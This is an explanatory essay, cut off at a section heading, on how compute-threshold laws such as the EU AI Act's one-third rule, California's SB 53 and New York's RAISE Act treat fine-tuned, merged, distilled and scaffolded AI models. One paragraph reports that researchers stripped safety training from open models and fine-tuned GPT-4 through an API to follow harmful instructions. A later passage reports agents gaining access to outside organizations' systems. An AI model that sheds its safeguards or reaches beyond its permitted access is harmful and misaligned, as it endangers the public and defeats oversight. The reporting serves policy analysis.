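# How compute-threshold laws treat fine-tuned, merged and distilled models and the systems built on them

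## Training compute, derivatives and the unit a law regulates

A compute threshold is a legal rule that picks out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act each contain one, and a 2023 US executive order applied one nationwide. Developers of models above the threshold have additional duties. Depending on the law, they must test their models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or publish how they manage catastrophic risk.

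A compute-threshold law is easiest to apply when one company trains a model from scratch and releases it. But a second firm may take that finished model and train it a little further, average its weights with another model's, use its outputs to train a smaller model, or build an agent around it without changing it. Anything made in these ways is a derivative. Whether the law covers a derivative depends on which operations count toward the threshold and, more fundamentally, on what kind of thing the law regulates.

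### Estimating training compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using data so that the model's predictions improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP measures total computation, whereas manufacturers rate their chips' speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

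Nobody counts the operations one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, offer developers two ways of estimating them. One works from the design of the model. For many large language models the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The six is a tally of the work done per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward from the error, to find out how each weight should change, takes about four more. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

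6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

That is a small model by the standards of these laws. The AI Act's threshold for the most advanced models, 10^25 FLOP, is about 130 times higher, and the American laws' threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is about 1,300 times higher.

Since the formula multiplies model size by the amount of data, a small model can have more training compute than a large one. Another of the Commission's examples has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission considers this convenient because a single number replaces separate limits on model size and data.

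The other method uses hardware data. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. For an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, the Commission assumes 300 trillion operations per second at 50 percent utilization, which gives roughly 10^23 FLOP. It accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 percent, a margin that matters only to developers close to a threshold. Heim and Koessler were similarly unconcerned about the details because the compute behind notable models had been growing about fourfold a year.

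### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper sets out the case for training-compute thresholds in detail, though others had suggested them before and the executive order had already adopted one. Much of their argument is about timing. A regulator may want a developer to secure its computers against theft while a model is still in training, or to warn the authorities before release. Capabilities can't be tested until there is a model, and the number of users is unknown until people start using it. An estimate of training compute is available earlier, because a company about to spend millions of dollars on a training run will already have worked out how many operations it needs.

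Training compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model is more useful to someone who wants to misuse it, and people will rely on it more widely, so its failures matter more.

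The other advantages in the paper are practical. Training compute is cheap to calculate, and a cloud company can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. It also tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the computing for a 10^26-operation run costs about $70 million and for a 10^25 run about $7 million, so universities and most startups fall below a high threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) report in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that only around 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10^26.

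Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. A capable model may do little harm in a society that is well prepared for it, while a small specialized one could be hazardous. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the threshold as an initial filter. Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to examine it. Evaluations of the model's capabilities should then determine which safeguards are needed, apart from a few precautions that the developer can drop later if they prove unnecessary. European law already uses a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess systemic risks if they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The Commission defends its own use of compute as an imperfect proxy but the most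 suitable approach at present.

Critics such as Sara Hooker expected compute thresholds to become obsolete quickly, even as a filter. Her 2024 paper, which Heim and Koessler answer, also questioned the link between compute and risk. Heim and Koessler accepted that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability, and that pre-training, the long first run on broad data, might come to matter less, but they expected both changes to be gradual. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) examines the second change. While progress came mainly from ever larger pre-training runs, regulators could identify the leading developers by tracking scarce chips and energy, and could roughly predict the next model's abilities. Rules that rely on those conditions weaken as developers find other ways to build AI.

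Heim and Koessler argue that thresholds are hard to evade because a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model. That is true for a given design and training method if the developer starts from scratch. But a developer who makes a derivative of somebody else's finished model benefits from the original training compute without having to repeat it. For this reason, Pistillo and Villalobos treat fine-tuning and distillation as potential legal loopholes.

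Heim and Koessler proposed excluding later training from the compute count. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total. The largest share they knew of was about 14 percent, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also argued that downstream firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model, and that measuring each version again would burden many of these firms for little gain. Legislators have mostly chosen to count later training. The EU total includes compute used for fine-tuning and for generating some synthetic data, and California and New York also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

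### Ways of making a derivative

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, either on new data or by reinforcement learning, where a scoring procedure rewards the model's better attempts. It changes the weights and uses new training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that it is technically the same operation as pre-training. It differs in the amount of training, the choice of data and the effect, which is usually to sharpen or redirect abilities the model already has. For instance, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts, and developers fine-tune nearly every model before release so that it follows instructions.

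Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model. In the simplest case, the models share a structure, and someone averages each weight in the first with its counterpart in the second. The merged model has new weights but takes almost no additional compute to make. Averaging two models of 3.8 billion parameters takes under 10 billion operations, about ten trillion times fewer than training one of them took in the Commission's example. If a law counted only the operations performed by the person merging the models, the total would be practically zero.

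In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The first version of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The student has its own weights, and training it uses new compute, often far less than training the teacher did. The teacher does not change, and its owner may not know about the distillation if the outputs came through an ordinary paid account.

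A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts. In a coding agent, the model proposes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model tries again until the program works. Adding a scaffold involves no training, so the model's weights and training compute stay the same. It increases inference compute (the operations a model performs when people use it), which none of the thresholds include.

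In a composite system, software connects several models that work together. One might draw up a plan, another write the code and a third look for mistakes. As with merging, there is no new training, but each model keeps its own weights. It is unclear whether a law about models applies to the whole system or only to its parts. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no common distinction between a "model" and a "system", and that regulators would have to supply one. They use "model" for the weights and source code, and "system" for everything beyond those, including calls to other models.

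Products mix these methods. A company can fine-tune a merged model and then put a scaffold around it, so "the model" could refer to the merged model, the fine-tuned version or the whole system.

### What a law can attach to

Legal duties always fall on people or companies, but laws differ in what triggers those duties. The trigger is broadly a model, a developer, or a system in use.

A small recruitment company might download a large, openly available model, fine-tune it on old job applications and build an agent that ranks candidates. If a rule regulates models, the authorities must decide whether the fine-tuned version is a new model and, if so, whether the recruitment company is responsible for it. Under the EU's guidelines, the company generally isn't responsible unless the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. A rule that regulates developers is easier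 to apply. It doesn't cover the recruitment company, which is small, however much the company has changed the weights, but it may cover the original developer because of its size. If a rule regulates systems in use, it applies to the agent because it ranks job applicants, and the origin of the model hardly matters.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues for focusing on context and data because a fixation on compute diverts resources from better signs of harm. The essay still accepts compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, a role similar to that of Heim and Koessler's filter. Heim and Koessler want most AI rules to ignore training compute altogether, and would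 address hiring discrimination partly through rules on the AI application.

Whether a law regulates models, developers or uses matters greatly for derivatives. If it regulates models, someone has to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Regulating developers avoids that problem but misses a capable derivative held by a small firm. Rules on use can cover a product whatever it was made from, but they apply only to known uses, and a general-purpose model can serve purposes its maker never listed.

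In practice, legislators combine triggers. SB 53 sets one threshold for the model, at 10^26 operations, and another for the developer, at $500 million in annual revenue, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that most of the duties apply only when both are met. New York's amended law sets the same two thresholds (New York State Senate, *Section 1420*). The AI Act sorts general-purpose models by compute, places the resulting duties on whoever puts the model on the market under its own name, and regulates high-risk uses in separate chapters. The executive order refers to "dual-use foundation models", the AI Act to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the state laws to "frontier models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that these terms are not synonymous, though all of them are meant to cover the most advanced systems.

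### Thresholds and legal status in December 2026

Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). This is the current status of the five measures that have shaped the debate over derivatives.

- Executive Order 14110 (United States, October 2023): reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.
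- AI Act (European Union, in force since August 2024): 10^23 FLOP, with certain output types, is the indicative sign of a general-purpose AI model, and above 10^25 FLOP the law presumes systemic risk. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement with fines, and 2 August 2027 as the deadline for models that were on the market before the duties began.
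- SB 1047 (California): more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning of such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and it never took effect.
- SB 53 (California): more than 10^26 operations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) records, and it has been in effect since 1 January 2026.
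- RAISE Act (New York): more than 10^26 operations. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, dates the signing to 19 December 2025. The legislature replaced the text in 2026, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Registration for large developers is already open, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

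## The view that only large modifications should create new duties: the EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, state that models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models" and that the modifier's duties should then cover only the modification. But no article specifies how large a change must be before the modifier becomes a provider.

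The Act defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system but has no comparable definition for models. In the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk rules or alters its intended purpose. The Commission addressed modified models in its guidelines instead. It approved the draft text on 18 July 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines that November, with different paragraph numbers. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

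### A significant change and its indicative sign

The European Commission starts from ordinary product law. Under its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, a product may count as new if someone has overhauled it to change its original performance, purpose or type. Smaller changes leave it the same product. The Commission applies the same idea to models, so a downstream modifier becomes a provider only by making "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk".

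A small firm would struggle to apply such a test, so the Commission added an indicative threshold. Under this one-third rule, it generally considers the change significant if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The test of significant change and the one-third threshold can give different results. A company that uses half the original compute to teach a model one narrow skill could argue that nothing significant has changed. Someone who removes a model's refusals to help with weapons might use far less than a third of the original compute, yet the change in systemic risk could be large, and on the wording of the test that person might be a provider. The European Commission makes this reading harder to defend in its FAQ, where it explains that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a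 third of the original compute. The guidelines also spell out exceptions in both directions for the 10^23 FLOP criterion, so a model below it can still be a general-purpose model if it is unusually capable, but the section on modifiers has no matching paragraph. A firm well under a third would reasonably conclude that it has no new duties, though it can't be certain, since the Commission insists that every case needs its own assessment.

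The Commission argues that the high threshold lets most developers build on existing models without excessive burden. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually adds about 1 percent to a model's compute, which supported the Commission's view that most fine-tuning is minor. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

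The Commission gives several reasons for imposing duties above the one-third threshold. Authorities, and firms that build on the model, may need to know how its properties have changed. A modification of that size has probably used a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For systemic-risk models, the Commission also believes that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a modification will alter the risk. This suggests that the original provider is expected to anticipate other firms' smaller modifications and allow for them in its own risk assessment. Much of the disagreement about the rule is about whether providers can do this.

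The Commission doesn't explain why it chose a third rather than a tenth or a half. How the rule works is a separate question from whether the evidence on capabilities supports that threshold.

### Why the threshold is a share of the original

The approximation for training compute, 6 × P × D, shows why the Commission made the threshold relative. If a firm trains all P parameters of an existing model on D′ new tokens, the modification takes about 6 × P × D′ operations. Divided by the original compute, this gives:

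(6 × P × D′) / (6 × P × D) = D′ / D

The number of parameters cancels out, so for conventional fine-tuning the one-third rule depends roughly on whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission's example model, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, has a threshold of about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion new tokens. A model ten times larger, trained on the same data, would have a threshold ten times higher, but this would still correspond to 1.1 trillion tokens. In this respect, the rule achieves the Commission's aim of treating models equally regardless of their size.

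The one-third rule also treats models differently depending on how much data they were trained on. The Commission's 600-million-parameter example was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need to train it on 12 trillion more to reach a third. That is about eleven times as much new data as the 3.8-billion-parameter model would require, although that model is much larger. When developers train small models on more data, downstream modifiers can therefore do more training before they reach the threshold.

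An earlier draft of the rule used fixed amounts of compute. It was published in April 2025 by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* proposed 10^22 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model, a tenth of the final figure. A modifier would become a provider at a third of the draft figure, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. For systemic-risk models the amount was about 3 × 10^24, a third of 10^25. Under the lower limit, a firm could have fine-tuned the 3.8-billion-parameter model on roughly 130 billion tokens before becoming a provider. With a model ten times larger, it would have reached the limit at 13 billion tokens.

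Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two texts and describes the threshold as unchanged. The fraction is still one third, but the draft applied it to a regulatory threshold, while the final text applies it to the compute of the particular model. For a model with 10^24 FLOP, this raised the limit about a hundredfold, from 3 × 10^21 to 3.3 × 10^23.

Altered versions of the fixed amounts remain as fallback values, which apply if the modifier cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it.

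| Situation | April 2025 draft | Adopted guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Modifying a general-purpose model without systemic risk | More than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | More than a third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is unknown |
| Modifying a systemic-risk model | More than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | More than a third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if it is unknown |
| Original below 10^25 FLOP, total above it | Full systemic-risk duties if the modifier knows, or should know, the original compute | No separate rule for modifiers |
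| The original provider changes its own model | A distinct model above the fixed amounts | Always the same model |

### What a modifier has to do

A modifier who becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model takes on modest duties. It must document the changes and the new training data, adopt a copyright policy for that data and publish a summary of it. A firm outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative. The original provider remains responsible for everything else. A modifier that releases the result under a genuinely free and open-source license doesn't need the documentation or the representative, but it still needs the copyright policy and the data summary.

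The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified version also has capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, with its compute estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of how it arrived at the number. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The consultation draft stated that these duties extended beyond the modification, and that the modifier should assess the risks of the whole model anew, using whatever information about the original it could get. The adopted text omits that sentence but requires the modifier to comply with the systemic-risk obligations, and it is hard to see how anyone could evaluate only the changed part of a model.

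A modifier can contest the presumption by showing that its version is not among the most advanced models. This should become easier for derivatives of older models as the field advances. The modifier can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as ways of managing systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.

In one case, a company can become a model's provider without modifying the model. A developer outside the EU may clearly exclude the Union from its model's distribution and use. If another company nevertheless builds the model into a product and sells that product in the Union, the Commission considers the second company the model's provider, even though it contributed none of the training compute.

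### Who did the modifying

The one-third rule applies only to downstream modifiers, so it matters who made the change. A company that downloads a model's weights and trains them on its own computers is clearly the modifier. It is less clear who the modifier is when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through an API, an interface for using the model remotely. The customer uploads examples and chooses some settings, but the original developer's machines do the training, and the developer usually keeps the new weights.

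Under a footnote in the guidelines, the European Commission will decide case by case whether the original provider or the downstream actor modified the model, and an important factor "may be" who controls the weights. In most API fine-tuning, the original provider controls them, so it would probably count as the modifier. The customer would then have no duties as a modifier, however much compute the job used, and the provider would have to cover the customized version in its own risk assessment. The Commission could still decide that the customer modified the model, for example if the customer dictated every detail of a very large training run.

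Changes by the original provider fall under a different rule. The Commission says a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and it counts everything the provider, or someone working on its behalf, does to the model after that as part of the same model, both before and after release. The Commission adopted this broad definition because distillation, merging and similar techniques make it difficult to tell where one model ends and the next begins. A provider could therefore use more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, and the result would still legally be the same model. As the table shows, the AI Office had first proposed that large changes by the provider would also create distinct models.

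The original provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, for a systemic-risk model, assess the risks continuously. But two companies can make an identical change with different legal consequences. If the original provider adds 20 percent to a systemic-risk model's training compute, its continuing duties cover the change, while an independent company that makes the same addition has no provider duties for it. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that AI regulation should not favor one way of organizing the value chain over another without a good reason. By that standard, the Commission needs to justify the difference. Its best justification is that the original provider has the records and staff to assess its changes, while a small modifier often has neither.

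### Unknown compute in the original model

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to fine-tune a systemic-risk model that was trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company knows the original figure, its threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The modification used only about 8 percent of the original compute, so the company does not become a provider.

If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP, about 3.3 × 10^24. This is six times lower than the threshold would be if the company knew the figure, so the same modification exceeds it, and the company has to notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties. The gap can be wider for models just below the systemic-risk level. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold is 3 × 10^24 when the modifier knows that figure and 3.3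 × 10^22 when it doesn't, a factor of ninety.

This is partly reasonable, because a modifier who faces a stricter rule has a reason to find out the original compute, and knowing it helps the modifier judge its own effect on the model. Developers of open models often publish the number of parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate the compute. But the modifier can't always get this information. The Commission's FAQ lists computational resources among the items that providers document for the authorities, but not among those they must give to firms building on the model. Contracts could help. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) recommends that providers and licensees allocate responsibilities by contract because the Act doesn't do it for them, and such a contract could sensibly require the provider to disclose its training compute.

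### A total above the threshold with a small addition

A second company starts with a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, and uses another 2.5 × 10^24 to modify it. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold. But the added compute is only 31 percent of the original, less than the required third (about 2.7 × 10^24). This raises the question of who must notify the Commission.

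Under the April draft, a modifier whose additions took a model over the systemic-risk threshold would have had new duties, provided it knew or could reasonably be expected to know the original model's compute. The AI Office explained that it had a separate condition for this case because the original model had never been above the threshold, so nobody had assessed its systemic risks. Without the condition, the modifier would create a systemic-risk model that no one had examined.

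The adopted section on modifiers does not contain this condition. Under the one-third rule alone, apparently nobody has to notify. The modifier is not a provider. The original provider has no reason to notify, since its own model is still at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another firm's work is not part of that model's lifecycle.

The Commission could argue against that conclusion. The presumption of systemic risk depends on cumulative training compute, which normally includes the original training. The modifier also fits the Act's definition of a provider fairly well. And since the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could treat crossing 10^25 as a significant change in systemic risk. It might also designate the model. But all of these depend on the Commission finding out about the model, which usually happens through notification.

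The gap is narrow, because an addition of up to a third can take a model past 10^25 FLOP only if the original used more than 7.5 × 10^24. Within that range, however, the fallback values make the outcome depend, oddly, on what the modifier knows. A modifier who adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP with no way of knowing the original compute becomes a provider, because the fallback threshold is only 3.3 × 10^22, while one who knows the original compute can make the same addition without becoming a provider. The condition in the draft avoided the worst of this, and the reason for including it still holds.

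### A chain of modifications

A model takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Three independent firms then modify it in turn, and each increases the compute of the version it receives by 30 percent.

| Firm | Compute added | Running total | Addition as a share of the model received | Addition as a share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| Second firm | 1.95 × 10^24 | 8.45 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
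| Third firm | 2.54 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 30% | 51% |

Together, the firms have more than doubled the training compute and taken the model past the systemic-risk threshold. Whether any of them has become a provider depends on what "the original model" means. If it means the model each firm received, none has, but if it means the first model in the chain, the second and third firms have, because both exceeded a third of that model's training compute.

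The section on modifiers does not settle this. The second reading makes some sense, since a modification below the threshold does not create a new provider and so arguably leaves the original model in place. But the third firm would have to know the compute of a model two steps back, which it may never have seen. Even on that reading, firms could stay below the threshold by each adding 30 percent of the first model's compute. Four such additions would take the total from 5 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25, with no firm reaching a third on either reading.

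The Commission partly guards against deliberate splitting by counting work done on behalf of the original provider as the provider's own. A provider therefore can't hand the training to a series of contractors and disclaim the result. But no rule adds together the contributions of independent firms.

### A modification larger than the original

By 2026 at least one company had modified a model using far more than a third of the original's training compute. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2. After users found references to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Cursor confirmed that it was the base. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and the rest came from Cursor's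 own training. By that account, the modification used about three times as much compute as the original, which is about nine times the one-third threshold.

Cursor used the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5 in May 2026. This time, Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of the total compute, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). That is more than five times the compute used to train the base model.

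If Composer is a general-purpose model and Cursor has placed it on the EU market, Cursor is its provider under the one-third rule. It is unclear whether Composer is general-purpose. The guidelines treat code as a form of text, which suggests that it is, but they exclude models that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks, whatever their compute. Assuming all the compute Cursor reports counts under the EU rules, Composer 2 would also cross the systemic-risk threshold if the base model had more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Composer 2.5 would if the base model had more than 1.5 × 10^24.

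These models weaken the assumption that downstream work is a small addition to somebody else's model. Duties "limited to the modification" also seem strange here, because the modification accounts for most of the training. But the one-third rule handles these models easily, since it makes a company that does most of the training the provider, which is surely the right result.

### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

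The debate about the EU's rule is part of a broader disagreement over who should be responsible. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) set out the options shortly before the AI Office published its draft. The paper's category of downstream developers is wider than the Commission's category of downstream modifiers under the one-third rule, because it includes firms that change a model's behavior only by adding a scaffold.

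Supporters of direct duties for modifiers point out that a modifier can undo what the original developer did to comply with the law. Researchers have removed the safety training from open models at low cost while preserving most of the models' abilities. One group fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions, evading the company's checks on the training data. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also accidentally make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If the law regulates only the original developer, a modifier who creates a risk has no duty to test for it or report it.

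This evidence is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's assumption, in its April 2025 consultation draft, that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. That may have been true if the original models weren't dangerous enough for the loss of their safeguards to matter much, but it is a poor basis for a rule that covers more capable models. Training compute measures the effort that went into a modification, and removing a safeguard takes very little effort.

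The main argument against placing duties directly on those who modify models is that there are so many of them. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and that Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 client organizations to 18,000 during 2023. Those who modify models include hobbyists, hospitals and large corporations. A single set of duties would be excessive for most of them and would burden the smallest most. Many modifications are useful, since the original developers lack the time and expertise to adapt their models to every field, and some make the models safer. There are also few verified cases of a downstream modification causing concrete harm, although Williams and colleagues note that such causation is hard to prove.

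Modifiers may also be unable to carry out the duties. A firm with only API access can't inspect the weights or see how the original developer trained them. A firm with the weights can do more but may know little about the original training data. Direct duties would also do little about malicious modifiers, who would ignore them.

Regulators could instead require the original developers to guard against harmful modifications, for example by restricting what customers can fine-tune. Williams and colleagues expect some regulation of this kind to be necessary. These rules would apply to fewer and better-funded companies, and they work best where the developer keeps control of the weights. But nobody can foresee every modification, and developers have little control over weights they have already published. A developer liable for everything its customers do might also forbid useful changes along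 with dangerous ones.

A lighter option is to rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. Williams and colleagues favor guidance now, together with duties on original developers. They also want governments to prepare narrow duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These duties might include testing for new dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents.

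The one-third rule is already a form of direct regulation, though a very narrow one. Williams and colleagues would select modifiers who are likely to create unacceptable risk, whereas the Commission selects those who do a lot of training. Its rule identifies a company like Cursor but usually misses someone who strips the safeguards from a powerful open model. The rule is a sensible way to decide who should write the documentation for a substantially new model, but a much weaker way to control systemic risk. Controlling that risk would depend on the Commission choosing to use the broader test of "significant change".

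### Enforcement since August 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. His *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties.

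The letters went to more than thirty companies that develop models or place them on the market, not to businesses that merely integrate a model into a product, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October the commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, links these requests to incidents in which agents running on the companies' own models gained access to outside organizations' systems.

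None of these accounts mentions a downstream modifier or the one-third rule, and there is no public sign that the Commission has applied the rule to anyone yet. The AI Office has opened a channel for firms to report the provider of a model they build on. This may eventually alert the office to disputes over modified models, though the channel is not designed for complaints about modifiers.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows no change to the definitions of "provider" or "placing on the market", on which the Commission's reasoning about modifiers depends. The best-known changes postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

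The one-third figure is in the guidelines, so the Commission can revise it without new legislation. It has promised to do so if technology or the market changes enough, but has not yet published a revised figure.

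## The view that all compute behind a model should be counted: merging, distillation and synthetic data

The one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model, but not how much compute counts toward the model's total. That total matters because the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. Most of a derivative model's abilities can come from compute that another company paid for, so one view is that the total should include all the compute behind the model, whoever used it. EU law is close to this view for merged models but far from it for distilled ones.

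The relevant article of the Act refers only to the cumulative computation used for training. Under recital 111, this covers compute used for anything a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model). In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission builds on the recital with a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Because training methods change quickly, the Commission gives examples instead of a complete list and may revise the exclusions.

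### What counts toward the total

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
| Training of weights that the developer merged, averaged or used as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a teacher model used in distillation | No |
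| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions | No |
| Evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work | No |
| Research and failed experiments that helped only by teaching the developers something | No |
| Repeating calculations during training to save memory | No |

In reinforcement learning, a reward model helps train the main model by scoring its answers, and a value function helps by predicting how well an attempt will turn out.

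The rule on discarded samples matters when a developer generates far more data than it keeps. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them all to find the best 10. But if a data-generation experiment fails and the developer discards the results, none of that compute counts.

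Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be indistinguishable from other data on the web. The exemption is sensible for a developer who collects text written by other people's models. But as worded, it also covers a developer who generates data for its own model and then publishes it, which would lower the compute total without changing the model.

The Commission gives no reason for excluding the compute used to train the teacher model. The exclusion fits poorly with the general rule, because distillation is meant to pass on abilities the teacher gained in training.

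### A narrower count for ordinary models

The full list applies to systemic-risk models and to deciding whether a model is one. For other general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. A developer may therefore need two totals for the same model.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP for training and another 3 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data. Only the training compute counts toward whether the model is general-purpose, and it falls just under the indicative figure of 10^23. The cumulative total of 1.2 × 10^23 matters only for comparison with 10^25, which is far higher. With the narrower count, small developers don't have to track how they produced their data.

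It works less well where a model generates its own training material. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service that does not represent its position, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero. This Go program improved by playing against itself and searching through possible continuations. Producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so parameter updates accounted for only about a five-hundredth of the compute.

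AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but reinforcement learning for language models works in a similar way. The model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the scores. It is unclear whether generating those attempts "directly" contributes to the parameter updates or counts as producing data. The answer also affects the one-third rule, because the Commission uses the same definitions there. If the compute used to generate the attempts doesn't count, a company that modifies an ordinary model mainly through reinforcement learning could look much further from the threshold than it is.

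### A merger above the threshold

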